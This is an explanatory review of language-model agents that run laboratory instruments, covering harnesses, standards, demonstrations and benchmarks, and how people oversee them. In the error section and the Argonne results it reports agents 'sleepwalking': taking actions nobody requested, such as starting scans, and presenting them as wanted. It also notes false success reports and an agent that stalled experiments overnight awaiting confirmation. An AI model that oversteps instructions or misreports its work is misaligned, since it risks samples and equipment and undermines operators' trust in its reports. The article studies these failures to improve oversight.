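# Language model agents that run scientific instruments: reliability, self-correction and human oversight

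## What it means for a language model to run an instrument

An instrument agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that operates laboratory equipment. It chooses an action, reads what the equipment returns, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. Since 2023, when the Coscientist system planned and ran chemical reactions on laboratory robots, researchers have used such models to operate pipetting machines, robot arms, microscopes, X-ray beamlines and parts of quantum computers. Such agents could help because much of the work on these machines is repetitive and their control software is hard for newcomers to learn. But a mistake can use up a sample or break a part, and the model may not detect it. How often this happens, and how closely a person has to watch, depends a good deal on how the model's commands reach the machine.

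### From text to motion

A language model only produces text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software draws a token using these probabilities, so the same request can lead to different output when repeated. To move a motor, the model needs a harness, which is the software around it that supplies its tools, memory, logs and limits. The harness gives the model a written description of each tool, with its name, its arguments and their types. The model then outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

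*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes four laboratory systems that follow this pattern. In one of them, a reactor that grows thin films one layer of atoms at a time, the model writes its request in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A parser turns the JSON into a call to one of a small set of Python functions, which sends the request over a network connection to LabVIEW, the program that controls the reactor.

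Some agents write code instead. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez, 2025) describes one of the simplest possible versions. The program sends a goal to an OpenAI model, gets back a Python script, runs it on a source meter (a device that applies a voltage and measures the current), and puts the output or error message into the next prompt. It repeated this loop until it had measured the current through a light-sensitive resistor over a range of voltages. Xie and colleagues caution that the method does not yet suit experiments that need decisions in under a second.

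Generated code can do anything that the instrument's programming interface allows, whereas a tool call can do only what somebody has built a tool for. The flexibility of code helps with unusual measurements but makes it harder to list in advance what might go wrong.

### One command, start to finish

A scanning tunnelling microscope at Boston College shows most clearly what a single command involves. The microscope moves a sharp tungsten tip just above a surface and maps the surface by measuring the tiny current between them. The tip has to end in a clean point, and operators can spend hours pulsing it with voltage or pressing it into the sample until the images are sharp. Cheng, Xu and colleagues gave this task to language models through a harness called Quailbot (*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, 2026).

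The model receives a prompt asking it to make the tip fit for measurement. It plans in text and picks one of four tools. Get reads a parameter, Set writes one, Ramp steps a parameter from one value to another, and Act triggers a named action. Suppose the model picks Act to apply a voltage pulse. The harness first checks the request against a workspace file in which the operator has declared the permitted parameters and actions. It refuses every call that would change the instrument's state until the operator enables such calls. An accepted call goes to the driver, the software that translates it into the microscope controller's commands, and the controller applies the pulse. The harness then collects the readbacks, which are the values or images that the operator has linked to that action. It logs the request and the results, and returns the results to the model before the model can choose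 again.

The readbacks change what the agent does next. In one 71-minute run, the agent stopped a scan halfway and pulled the tip back because the partial image showed a bump rising towards the tip. Later it found debris in an area it had expected to be clean and lengthened its next walk across the sample by half.

But no sensor measures the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip, so the readbacks never include it, even though it determines whether the images are any good. This is a hidden state, meaning a physical condition that affects the result but that the interface does not report. In a second run, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, two identical pulses of 5 volts for one millisecond had opposite effects. The first left the tip ending in a cluster of several points, and the second left it sharp. The agent could only infer this from the next image, as a person would have had to.

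### Memory, manuals and helpers

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole history again each time. This running text, called the context, disappears when the session ends, and anything that must last longer needs storage outside the model. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, in an agent for an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago. The software converts notable messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and stores them. Later, it adds the stored messages most similar to the current one to the context.

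Quailbot stores facts in its memory and keeps general procedures separately as "skills". By the end of the experiments, the memory held 40 entries, including a sequence of motor steps that is safe on one sample and dangerous on another. Only the skills' names and one-line descriptions stay in the context, and the model opens a skill's full text when it needs it.

Retrieval also works on manuals. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected models to an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. They split the code documentation into chunks of at most 1,000 characters. Their agent, AILA, looks up the chunks relevant to a request before it writes a script. They left out the instructions for factory calibration and laser alignment, where a small coding error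 could seriously damage the instrument.

AILA is also a multi-agent design. A planner reads the request and passes it to one of two specialists, one for operating the microscope and one for analysing images. If a specialist cannot finish, it writes NEED HELP and the harness passes the job on. On ten test tasks, each tried three times, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70% in this arrangement and 58% as a single agent with all the tools. This is weak evidence for how to build an agent now, because it comes from only ten tasks and a model from 2024. Du and colleagues use sub-agents with their own context, so that searching for a lost feature does not fill up the main agent's context.

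### MCP and the Model Hardware Standard

A tool written for one harness usually works only there. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that connecting *n* agents to *m* instruments one pair at a time takes on the order of *n* × *m* pieces of software, and that a shared protocol reduces this to *n* + *m*. For software tools, the shared protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and donated to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Under MCP, a separate program called the server offers tools with machine-readable descriptions. Any harness with an MCP client can call these tools, regardless of how they work internally.

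In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) name three obstacles to fitting instruments into this scheme. Vendors' functions often load only inside the vendor's own program, many facilities forbid outside connections from the instrument's computer, and models send well-formed requests that make no physical sense. Their MCP server therefore checks hardware limits with fixed code that refuses any command outside set ranges. They ran the system on a simulator, and when they told the agent to tilt a microscope stage to 95 degrees, it passed the number on and the server refused because the limit was 80.

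Zhu and colleagues see a deeper problem. An instrument needs exclusive reservation, may take hours, consumes samples, can injure people, and returns numbers that mean little without units and uncertainty, and they argue that an MCP tool description can express none of this. Their claim is slightly overstated, since dos Reis and Dravid's descriptions include units and physical ranges, though that doesn't answer the point about reservation. Laboratories already had standards such as SiLA 2 for bench instruments and EPICS for accelerators and beamlines, but these assume client software that knows beforehand which command to send. Zhu and colleagues have proposed a replacement but have not yet implemented it.

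The Model Hardware Standard starts from the device. Anthropic began developing it with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, and in August 2026 opened a research preview for a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. Janelia scientist Arco Bast says in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) that connecting the equipment for a complicated experiment used to mean "weeks of work".

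Under the standard, each device gets a driver that accepts two basic kinds of command, read ("get temperature") and write ("set temperature"). The driver also lets agents and other machines on the network find the device. The user then adds plain-language tags for information that is missing from the code but that a paper manual or an experienced technician would supply, such as the weight of a robot arm. An agent can interview the user to collect these tags. The driver uses them to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, a post from an Amazon Web Services project taking part in the preview, also lists interlocks and emergency stops among the things a device declares.

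An agent that has never used the device reads this file, then operates the device through MCP, typed commands, or code files. Code files matter for long or fast tasks because they chain driver commands that the devices can carry out without model reasoning between steps.

It is hard to judge from outside how well the limits hold, because Anthropic had not published the text of the standard by 29 August 2026, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review by the consultancy noze. The reference file also depends on what somebody thought to put in the tags. A standard interface can pass on only what the instrument measures, so the atoms at the end of the tungsten tip stay hidden, as Cheng and colleagues note.

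### Scripts and optimisers

Laboratories automated their instruments long before language models could run them. A script runs set steps in a fixed order, with any branches its author foresaw. With an optimiser, people write the procedure and choose how to score the results, and an algorithm searches for the settings that score best. Many self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses, runs and interprets successive experiments, rely on optimisers.

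One of AILA's tools is a genetic algorithm that tunes the three gains of the feedback loop that keeps the force between the microscope's tip and the surface steady. It takes an image with each of three candidate settings, scores them by how closely the forward and backward scans agree, derives new candidates from the better ones, and repeats this for 15 generations. Over 45 images, the agreement rose from between 0.39 and 0.77 to above 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The algorithm can only change the three gains, so it cannot identify a dirty tip or the wrong sample as the problem.

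The X-ray agent had a task that looks similar, focusing a lens by moving it and measuring how wide a thin chromium line appeared. Its first scan was so far out of focus that the plot had no peak to measure. The agent repeated the scan, which went against the prescribed order of steps, and the harness issued a warning but let it continue. After eight positions, the agent settled on −193.5 millimetres. Du and colleagues used ordinary code to measure the drift between images automatically, so that this step did not depend on the model requesting it.

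Cheng and colleagues rightly argue that a scripted sequence cannot do their job, because nobody can know in advance what a pulse will do to the tip. But this does not show that the job needs a language model, since earlier systems, which they cite, had already closed the same loop with image classifiers and trained control policies. A language model adds the possibility of responding sensibly, or foolishly, to something that nobody programmed or trained for.

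An agent can also automate a task with a script, so that it no longer has to make each adjustment itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see where the beam went, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

### Five kinds of error

A plan can be wrong even when every command in it is valid. At Boston College, an agent's plan was to "shake" the tip by pressing it repeatedly into the surface, and it used the Ramp command to reach the target amplitude. The ramp was slow, so each shake lasted far longer than planned, and the operator had to correct the agent.

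A more ordinary mistake is to write wrong code or a wrong number. When a user asked AILA to set a feedback gain to 100, it ran a script that used a name it had never defined. Python stopped, the error message went back to the model, and the model returned to the documentation to try again. That kind of failure is visible at once, but code with a wrong number runs without an error message if the number is within the permitted range.

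An agent may also act outside its instructions, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". When a user asked GPT-4o to change the cantilever type in the atomic force microscope's software, it made the change, then brought the tip down to the surface and started a scan. In its closing message, the agent listed all three actions as if the user had wanted them.

Physical faults begin in the equipment. For example, the motor that moves the tunnelling microscope's tip across the sample jammed, and commands for 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. The agent did not cause the jam, but a record of its commands would look the same whether or not the tip had moved.

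A wrong reading is a mistake about what the data show. For example, the operator fitted a bent tip without telling the agent, and the agent reported that its image resolved the atomic lattice. The operator looked at the image and disagreed. A false success report is an agent's statement that a task is done when it is not, and it is the error most likely to go unnoticed in a run that nobody watches.

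One error can lead to another. During a protein test at the drug company Genentech, bubbles formed in the samples. Claude mistook the errors caused by this physical fault for software failures, and Buntz reports that its first response produced more foam. The AILA examples come from models of 2023 and 2024, but the bad ramp and the misread lattice date from July 2026, so newer models still produce bad plans and wrong readings.

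### Where the person stands

In the closest form of supervision, a person approves every action before it happens. A point where an action waits for permission is called an approval gate. Cheng and colleagues supervised their agent this way at first, while it was still learning the microscope. Waiting for approval slows the work, and Mandal and colleagues left human review out of AILA because the person would become the bottleneck.

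A laboratory can instead require approval only for listed actions. By default, the X-ray agent must ask permission before it runs Python or shell code, but it can use its other tools without asking unless the user decides otherwise. Zhu and colleagues propose sorting actions into four hazard classes and tying each approval to one task and its exact parameters. For example, permission to heat a sample to 80 degrees would not cover heating it to 180.

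A person may instead watch the run and be able to stop it. Later in the training at Boston College, the operator followed the control screen and the agent's transcript and sent corrections. The agent still needed two corrections during its "graduation" run.

When a person is on call, nobody watches the agent, so it has to ask for help. The X-ray agent does this by writing NEED HUMAN, which halts its loop. This fails if the agent does not detect that it needs help, and work stalls if nobody answers. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company, an agent working on a laser stopped for confirmation before steps that it judged even slightly risky, and noze recounts that some experiments stayed paused all night.

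In the loosest arrangement, a person reviews the work after the run ends. In two of the Boston College runs, the agent received a prompt and then no further human message until its final report. An expert then examined the raw images and their Fourier transforms, in which a regular lattice appears as distinct spots. This is an independent check, meaning a test of the result that does not rely on the agent's own judgement. It can expose a false report of success, but it comes too late to prevent a crashed tip or a used-up sample.

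## Demonstrations on chemistry robots, microscopes and beamlines

Most published evidence about agents that run instruments comes from demonstrations, in which the people who built a system give it a task and describe how it went. The strength of this evidence depends on how many times the agent tried the task, who judged whether it succeeded, and where people helped. The models behind the early systems are out of date, but builders still use many of the designs.

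### Coscientist

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) appeared one month after OpenAI released GPT-4 and described the system later named Coscientist. GPT-4 plans the work and can issue four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to another language model, which searches the web, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer. PYTHON runs calculations inside an isolated container, so that bad code cannot damage the computer. DOCUMENTATION searches the instrument's manual. EXPERIMENT runs the finished code on the laboratory equipment, or gives a person written instructions if no robot can do the job. After each command, GPT-4 receives the output, including any error message, and chooses the next command.

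The manual search filled gaps in GPT-4's knowledge. The model's training data ended in September 2021, and the pipetting robot, an Opentrons OT-2, had since gained a module that heats and shakes a plate of samples. Boiko and colleagues stored the manual's 14 sections as embeddings, lists of numbers used in retrieval. The software returned the sections closest to each of the planner's questions, up to 7,800 tokens.

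The first tasks were easy, such as colouring every other row of a plate, and the robot's plates closely matched the request. Then the agent had to use the light each well absorbed to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid. It answered correctly, but only after a person prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light.

The main test was a pair of reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-based fragments. One plate held the ingredients, including several possible reaction partners, two catalysts and two bases. The agent looked up the conditions and proportions on the web, picked suitable partners, calculated the volumes and wrote a Python protocol for the robot. The protocol used the wrong name for the heater-shaker, but the agent consulted the manual and corrected it, and the new version ran. The researchers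 analysed the mixtures by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate the components and identify them by the masses of their fragments, and found both target products.

This analysis is a fairly strong independent check, although it shows only that the products formed, not how much of each. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the chemical decisions. The agent's decisions varied between planning runs. For the same reaction, it chose bromobenzene in one run and *p*-nitroiodobenzene in another. The account of the physical work covers only one protocol, so it cannot show how often the agent would succeed.

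The repair of the robot code attracted a lot of interest, and Boiko and colleagues call this kind of self-correction the agent's most remarkable ability. In another of their examples, the agent wrote a calculation that needed a software package that wasn't installed, read the error message, and rewrote the code without the package. The new code ran but printed nothing, so the agent added a print command. In all these cases the computer's output showed that something was wrong, but physical faults don't show up this way. When code from Coscientist ran at Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely, the instrument injected an air bubble together with the caffeine sample. The code had executed successfully, and it was the researchers who pointed out the bubble in the results. Later work such as AutoLabs (2026) set out to test self-correction in a more controlled way.

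### Chemistry agents since 2023

ChemCrow appeared at about the same time as Coscientist. *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) says ChemCrow added chemistry-specific tools, but notes that most demonstrations of agents have stayed in simulated or low-stakes settings. LLM-RDF, from Ruan, Lu and colleagues in 2024, widened the scope to the end-to-end development of a chemical synthesis. ORGANA, from Darvish and colleagues in 2025, is a robotic assistant that runs the chemistry and characterises samples.

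The robotics are more advanced in *AgentChemist* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system that puts a robot arm on a mobile base. It uses Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images, for planning. The planner turns a request into a finite state machine, which lists the conditions an experiment can be in and the events that take it from one to the next. A second agent, built on the same model, monitors the cameras and sensors and decides when to move to the next condition. A smaller model trained for robot control steers the arm, and an audio agent estimates from contact sounds how much material the robot has dispensed.

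Wei and colleagues tested the system on weighing out granular solids and on titration, in which the robot adds one solution to another until the mixture reaches a target acidity. The robot adjusted its dispensing rate from live readings, and the system ran for eight hours without manual intervention, a long time compared with Coscientist's single protocol. The length of the run doesn't measure accuracy, since an agent can get some titrations wrong and still keep running.

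### Argonne's agents that learn from an operator

*Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents built for two very different machines at Argonne National Laboratory. One agent writes code, another reviews it, and a third interprets images. An administrator runs the code and asks the user for input.

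The system's distinguishing feature is its memory. When a person corrects the agents, a background agent decides whether to keep the correction and, if so, stores a generalised version of it as a problem paired with advice. On later tasks, the software retrieves the advice for similar problems. The model itself does not change, so a laboratory can teach the system with an expensive model and then run it with a cheaper one.

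The first machine is an X-ray nanoprobe, which scans a very narrow beam across a sample. Nobody may enter the room while the beam is on, so operators already work remotely. The agents' easiest task was to scan an area 100 micrometres square. A harder task was to find a bright particle in an image and move the beam to it. In the hardest task, they compared a diffraction image and a fluorescence image of the same area and looked for a particle that was bright in the first and lay apart from the clusters in the second.

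The other machine is a robot arm that makes thin polymer films. Vriza and colleagues removed the ready-made routines, so the agents had only low-level commands, such as opening a gripper. Moving a vial to a clamp took 8 steps, and moving a substrate (the plate that carries the film) to the coating station took 10. Making a whole film took 25 steps, starting with finding the right temperature and coating speed in a scientific paper.

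Each model tried each task four times, three times with the same prompt and once with a reworded one. The researchers scored the trials themselves. On the robot, they awarded a point for each correct step up to the first mistake that would have broken the process. At the nanoprobe, they checked a few elements, such as the choice of motors and the location. The table gives the average execution score in percent before and after teaching, calculated from the trial results in Vriza and colleagues' supplement.

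| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoprobe: scan an area | 33 → 100 | 67 → 100 | 42 → 83 | 100 |
| Nanoprobe: move to a particle | 63 → 88 | 100 → 100 | 50 → 63 | 100 |
| Nanoprobe: choose among particles | 0 → 50 | 50 → 75 | 25 → 25 | 100 |
| Robot: move a vial | 75 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Robot: move a substrate | 58 → 100 | 78 → 100 | 70 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
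| Robot: make a film | 24 → 64 | 33 → 100 | 35 → 100 | 68 → 100 |

OpenAI's o3, the newest of the four models, needed no teaching at the nanoprobe, but it called nonexistent functions in all four trials of the simplest robot task. In three of its four attempts at the film task, it listed all 25 steps but would have tried to uncap a vial that nothing was holding. Claude 3.5 moved the beam to a particle as asked, but then ran a scan that nobody had requested, in all four trials. Mandal and colleagues saw the same behaviour in AILA and called it sleepwalking.

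After teaching, a score of 100 shows mainly that an agent can retrieve and follow a corrected procedure, because the agents were retested on the same tasks after receiving corrections. It does not measure their success rate on new work. The four trials are also closer to one trial and a variation than to four independent tests. Vriza and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token, to zero. Before teaching, 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task got the same score in all three trials with the identical prompt.

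Vriza and colleagues conclude that teaching helps with sequences and function calls but not with understanding images. This is plausible, since GPT-4o mini never found the right particle in the hardest nanoprobe task, even after teaching. But GPT-4o found it in two of four trials after teaching and in none before, and that improvement could be due to learning or chance.

People wrote the guidance on how to read the two kinds of image, supplied the corrections, and approved the robot code before it ran. Vriza and colleagues also expect to need regular calibration, because instruments drift, and new teaching whenever somebody adds a device or procedure.

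The older models' weak point was reading images, but a newer Argonne agent has used live images to steer a beam. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026), researchers gave the agent the task in plain language, and it found the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip by using each X-ray image to decide where to scan next. Visiting teams often spend much of their limited beam time on such searches.

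### Calibrating qubits with k-agents

In a superconducting quantum processor, operators use microwave pulses to control the qubits, the processor's basic units of information. The best frequency and strength for each pulse drift over time, so the processor must be recalibrated. This work is repetitive and produces no physics results, but everything else the processor does depends on it. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, a system built to recalibrate three neighbouring qubits on a 16-qubit processor at Oxford.

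The user supplies the procedure in ordinary language, as in a laboratory manual. An execution agent breaks it into stages, each with one instruction and a rule for what to do next, both in ordinary language. At each stage, translation agents turn the instruction into code and the code runs. Inspection agents examine the resulting plots and write a report. The execution agent applies the rule to the report, then moves on, repeats the stage or goes back. It does not have to reread the experiment's whole history, which matters because language models tend to perform worse as their input grows.

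Each translation agent knows one type of experiment, and the system wakes only those that seem relevant. To prepare for this, a language model writes sample instructions for each agent, and the software computes their embeddings. When an instruction with embedding *e* arrives, each agent gets the score

*S* = max*ᵢ* (*e* · *eᵢ*),

where the *eᵢ* are the embeddings of that agent's samples. An agent therefore scores highly if even one of its samples is close to the instruction.

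In a test with 80 instructions and 17 of these agents, GPT-4o chose the correct experiment 97% of the time, which Cao and colleagues consider good enough for practical use. But if each instruction had an independent 3% chance of being translated into the wrong experiment, a procedure with 20 instructions would contain at least one error about 46% of the time. The system tries again if the code does not run, but this will not catch valid code for the wrong experiment.

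Cao and colleagues describe three demonstrations on the processor. In one, they deliberately moved a qubit's settings away from their best values and asked the agent to recalibrate it. The agent found that its first frequency measurement had recorded too few oscillations, so it repeated the measurement over a longer time. It then adjusted the other settings and ran randomised benchmarking, which measures the accuracy of operations by applying random sequences of them.

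The hardest demonstration was a search for pulses that entangle two qubits. The researchers wrote down a physicist's rules of thumb: raise the amplitude or move the frequency closer to the qubit's own after a success, and do the opposite after a failure. They also gave the inspection agents example plots of good and bad results. The search, limited to 100 experiments and 20 frequencies, took three hours and settled on 4,726 megahertz at an amplitude of 0.3049. The language model cost less than five dollars. In the last demonstration, the agent used the calibrated operations to entangle three qubits and measured how good the resulting state was.

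The language model judged each step, but the outcome was checked with physical measurements of the finished operations, which is better than relying on the agent's own verdict. The University of Oxford's *Developing AI agents for self-driving quantum laboratories* makes a stronger claim, that the system performs "on par with expert researchers". Cao and colleagues argue, rather loosely, that the model works at about the same speed as a person because it reads plots more slowly but writes code faster.

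They are more careful about what would carry over to other instruments. A bad pulse is very unlikely to damage a superconducting processor, so the agent can try again, which it could not do with a scarce sample. An operator also cannot step in halfway through a procedure and can only stop the whole program.

### An electron microscope and an X-ray diffractometer

In *TEM Agent*, Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin sample, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The agent uses four MCP servers: one for the microscope, one for a fast camera, and two for databases of earlier experiments. One of the database servers also sends data to a supercomputer.

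The model operates the microscope only through tool calls and writes no control code. The image tool, for example, takes a few simple inputs and runs about 35 lines of prewritten code that check the settings, connect the detector and transfer the data. Wall and colleagues designed every tool so that misuse would not damage the microscope.

The model in this microscopy system does not receive the images. When Wall and colleagues tried sending them, the images filled up the context, raised the cost, and were hard for the model to interpret. The tool now returns only the lowest and highest brightness and the standard deviation, a rough guide to contrast. These numbers were enough for one useful task, in which a user asked the agent to keep focusing until the standard deviation peaked. The agent changed the focus step by step until the standard deviation fell, then went back one step and reported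 that it had found the best focus.

Next the agent recorded a tilt series, a set of images from different angles from which software can reconstruct a sample in three dimensions. A person first set the height of the sample by hand. The agent then wrote a to-do list and tilted the sample, refocused and took an image at each angle. The series was short, from 0 to 20 degrees in steps of 5, whereas the laboratory's notes for the agent describe steps of one or two degrees. In a third experiment, the agent searched colleagues' notes for settings that had worked before and used a calculator tool to choose the focus and the spacing of the measurements. The researchers later turned the data into a sharp image of a gold nanoparticle.

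Wall and colleagues present one example of each task and judge the results themselves. They report that, given the same prompt, the agent proposed a different sequence of actions each time and often seemed to become "more creative" with repetition. It also confused "tilt" and "rotation" until they added a short glossary. They think software written for a specific task would probably still outperform any agent at it, and that an experienced operator remains necessary. The agent's strength is that it can put together a new routine from a sentence, which suits a laboratory where the users and samples keep changing.

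The agentic X-ray scientist at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California had to cope with a fault. Physicists there fire X-rays at a single crystal and work out its structure from how the X-rays scatter. They first have to determine how the crystal sits in the beam, which takes up much of their time. According to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model sent commands to the diffractometer, the machine that turns the crystal, then analysed the patterns and worked out the crystal's orientation. The test used the real facility but followed the steps of a simulated experiment.

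During the test, one of the motors that orient the sample developed a problem. The agent noticed, changed its approach and allowed for the fault in later steps. This is harder than repairing code, because an agent can detect a motor fault only by comparing what it commanded with what came back. TMI, lead researcher Zhantao Chen's materials institute at the University of Texas, also says the agent found and corrected alignment problems at a working synchrotron. Neither institution reports the number of runs or the size of the fault. Arun Bansil, the Northeastern physicist whose team presented the system, calls it "a real scientific collaborator". One corrected fault is a good sign, but it is not enough evidence for that description.

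### The model plans and tested code does the fine work

Many builders now have the model decide what to do and use ordinary code for whatever a person can specify exactly. At the Advanced Light Source in California, an agent that runs experiments on the particle accelerator writes out its plan so that people can review it before anything runs on the hardware. In one example from Berkeley Lab, the agent stepped the gap of a magnetic device up and down through 30 points, took five measurements at each, and plotted the effect on beam size.

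Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) turn this habit into a rule in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*. Fixed code should handle a step if people can define what it should produce and check the result without knowing where the experiment is heading. The model should make the decisions that depend on the scientific question and the results so far.

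They tried this on an atomic force microscope that applies a voltage through its tip and measures how the material beneath responds. The sample was a ceramic with domains, small regions that differ in their electrical polarisation. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to determine how the local domain structure affects polarisation switching, and left it to decide where to measure, what voltage to use and when to stop.

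The agent began with a scan 15 micrometres square. From the images, the model wrote code for three maps, showing the state of polarisation, the closeness to a domain wall (the boundary between two domains) and how mixed the local signal was. It also made a validity map that marked scratches and unreliable rows. About 76% of the area remained usable. For each measurement the model then chose one of the three maps and a strategy, which could be the highest value, the lowest value or something different from earlier sites. It never chose a coordinate. Fixed code calculated for every pixel *p*

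score(*p*) = *D*(*p*) × *V*(*p*) × *R*(*p*)

and sent the tip to the pixel with the highest score. *D* says how well the pixel fits the model's request and *V* how reliable a measurement there would be. *R* discourages repeats, as it drops to 0.05 at a pixel that the tip has already measured and recovers over the next five pixels. The microscope's server also rejected any plan outside set limits, such as a voltage above 8, and sent it back for correction.

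At each site the microscope swept the voltage up and down and recorded a loop. The first loop, at plus or minus 3.5 volts, was noisy and incomplete, so the agent raised the range to 4 volts and then to 4.5. After that it kept the range fixed so that the remaining eleven loops would be comparable. This was a sensible decision that an optimiser working on one loop at a time would not have made. The agent stopped by itself after 13 loops and 14 decisions, out of a limit of 25 decisions. The model rated eleven loops as good and two as noisy, and its confidence broadly matched the signal quality that ordinary code had calculated.

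This is one complete run, but Slautin and colleagues logged all of it, and the log is more informative than the fact that the run succeeded. Every site with low polarisation was also close to a domain wall, so the agent could not separate the effect of low polarisation from the effect of being near a wall. It went back three times to look for a site with low polarisation far from a wall. The researchers later searched the whole usable area and found none. The agent had rightly recorded this gap as a limitation of its results, but a few lines of code could have shown that further searching was pointless.

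The physics it learned is also modest. In their text, Slautin and colleagues describe a systematic variation in the width of the loops with distance to a wall, but in a figure caption they report "no significant trend".

The fixed code worked as intended. When the researchers rebuilt the coordinate picker from the stored maps, it chose the same pixel for 11 of the 13 measurements. Leaving out the validity map would have moved 10 of the 13 sites, 6 of them to less reliable areas. But the picker works from maps that the model designs. In four analyses of a single image file, the model repeatedly used the same physical ideas but turned them into noticeably different maps, so a second run might well have measured different sites. Dividing the work between the model and fixed code protects the instrument and makes each step traceable, but the choice of what to measure still varies with the model's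 maps.

Some tasks do not divide so neatly. The tunnelling microscope agent at Boston College, for example, had to choose each pulse itself.

### From one success to a failure rate

A single success is enough to show that a task is possible. Coscientist, for example, showed that a general-purpose language model can plan a palladium coupling and write the robot code for it. But a few successes give little information about how often an agent fails. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and four successes in a row with a rate as high as 53%. It takes 59 successes without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%.

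Builders of these systems usually adjust the prompts and tools until the system works, then describe the run that worked. This is a normal way to develop an instrument, but it leaves the earlier failures unreported. Vriza and colleagues, by contrast, list each scored trial with the reason it lost points. Slautin and colleagues published the full log of their run, including the search for a site that did not exist.

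It is also unclear how well a system would work in another laboratory. Wall and colleagues say they could add the language model quickly because they had already written the low-level control code and collected years of well-organised records. Cao and colleagues also need clean code and clear written procedures. They expect most laboratories to have standard documents already, but caution that material in the right form may not always exist and could take considerable effort to produce. A group that installed the same model on a less well-prepared instrument would probably get worse results.

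Slautin and colleagues argue that future tests should measure not only whether an agent completes an experiment, but also how consistent it is over repeated runs, whether it recovers from a wrong interpretation, and whether it stops at the right time. They want to compare the agent on these measures with fixed code that uses no language model. Researchers can do some of this without new experiments by replaying the evidence from a logged run to a different agent.

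## Benchmarks run on working microscopes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Its builders cannot report only the run that worked, so it gives a failure rate, which most demonstrations do not. Mandal and colleagues built one for AILA, their agent for an atomic force microscope, and two employees of the instrument maker Zeiss built one for agents that run X-ray microscopes.

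### AFMBench

Mandal and colleagues wrote AFMBench's 100 tasks by hand. An easy task is to withdraw the tip from the surface, and a harder one is to take two images of different sizes at the same spot and calculate the friction and roughness of each. In their first preprint, from January 2025, Mandal and colleagues class 56 of the tasks as basic and 44 as advanced. Most tasks need more than one tool, but only 17 need both of AILA's specialist agents, the one that operates the microscope and the one that analyses images.

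Only 66 tasks call the agent that operates the microscope, and several of the printed examples, such as counting grid squares, start from a saved image. The preprint therefore exaggerates when it describes every task as requiring physical work on the microscope.

Several researchers checked the results by reading AILA's logs and looking in the microscope's software to see whether a setting had changed or an image had been taken as requested. They recalculated friction and roughness with a separate image-analysis program. In the first preprint, a task counted as passed only if the answer was fully correct.

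On these terms, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 20 tasks and its older GPT-3.5 failed 45. The table gives the number of tasks each model passed, calculated from the percentages in the first preprint. In most "documentation" tasks, the agent has to find the code for a simple instrument command in the manual and run it.

| Task type | Tasks | GPT-4o passed | GPT-3.5 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 50 | 46 | 36 |
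| Analysis only | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Calculation only | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Combinations of these | 26 | 17 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 55 |

Mandal and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 scored zero on tasks that combine several kinds of work. But according to their totals, it passed about five of these tasks, so the zero can be correct only for some of the combinations. The gap between the models on these tasks is still very large.

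Bad code was the main cause of failure for both models. It accounted for 12 of GPT-4o's 20 errors, while five came from choosing the wrong agent or tool and three from not following instructions. GPT-3.5's errors were 30 in code and 15 in choosing the agent or tool. In one log, a user asked the agent to rotate the image by 20 degrees and then capture it. The agent's script used an undefined variable. The agent correctly identified the mistake and said it would fix the code, but the run ended there.

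GPT-3.5 made no instruction-following errors, but this is not evidence that it was the safer model, because an agent whose scripts often fail to run has fewer chances to go beyond its instructions.

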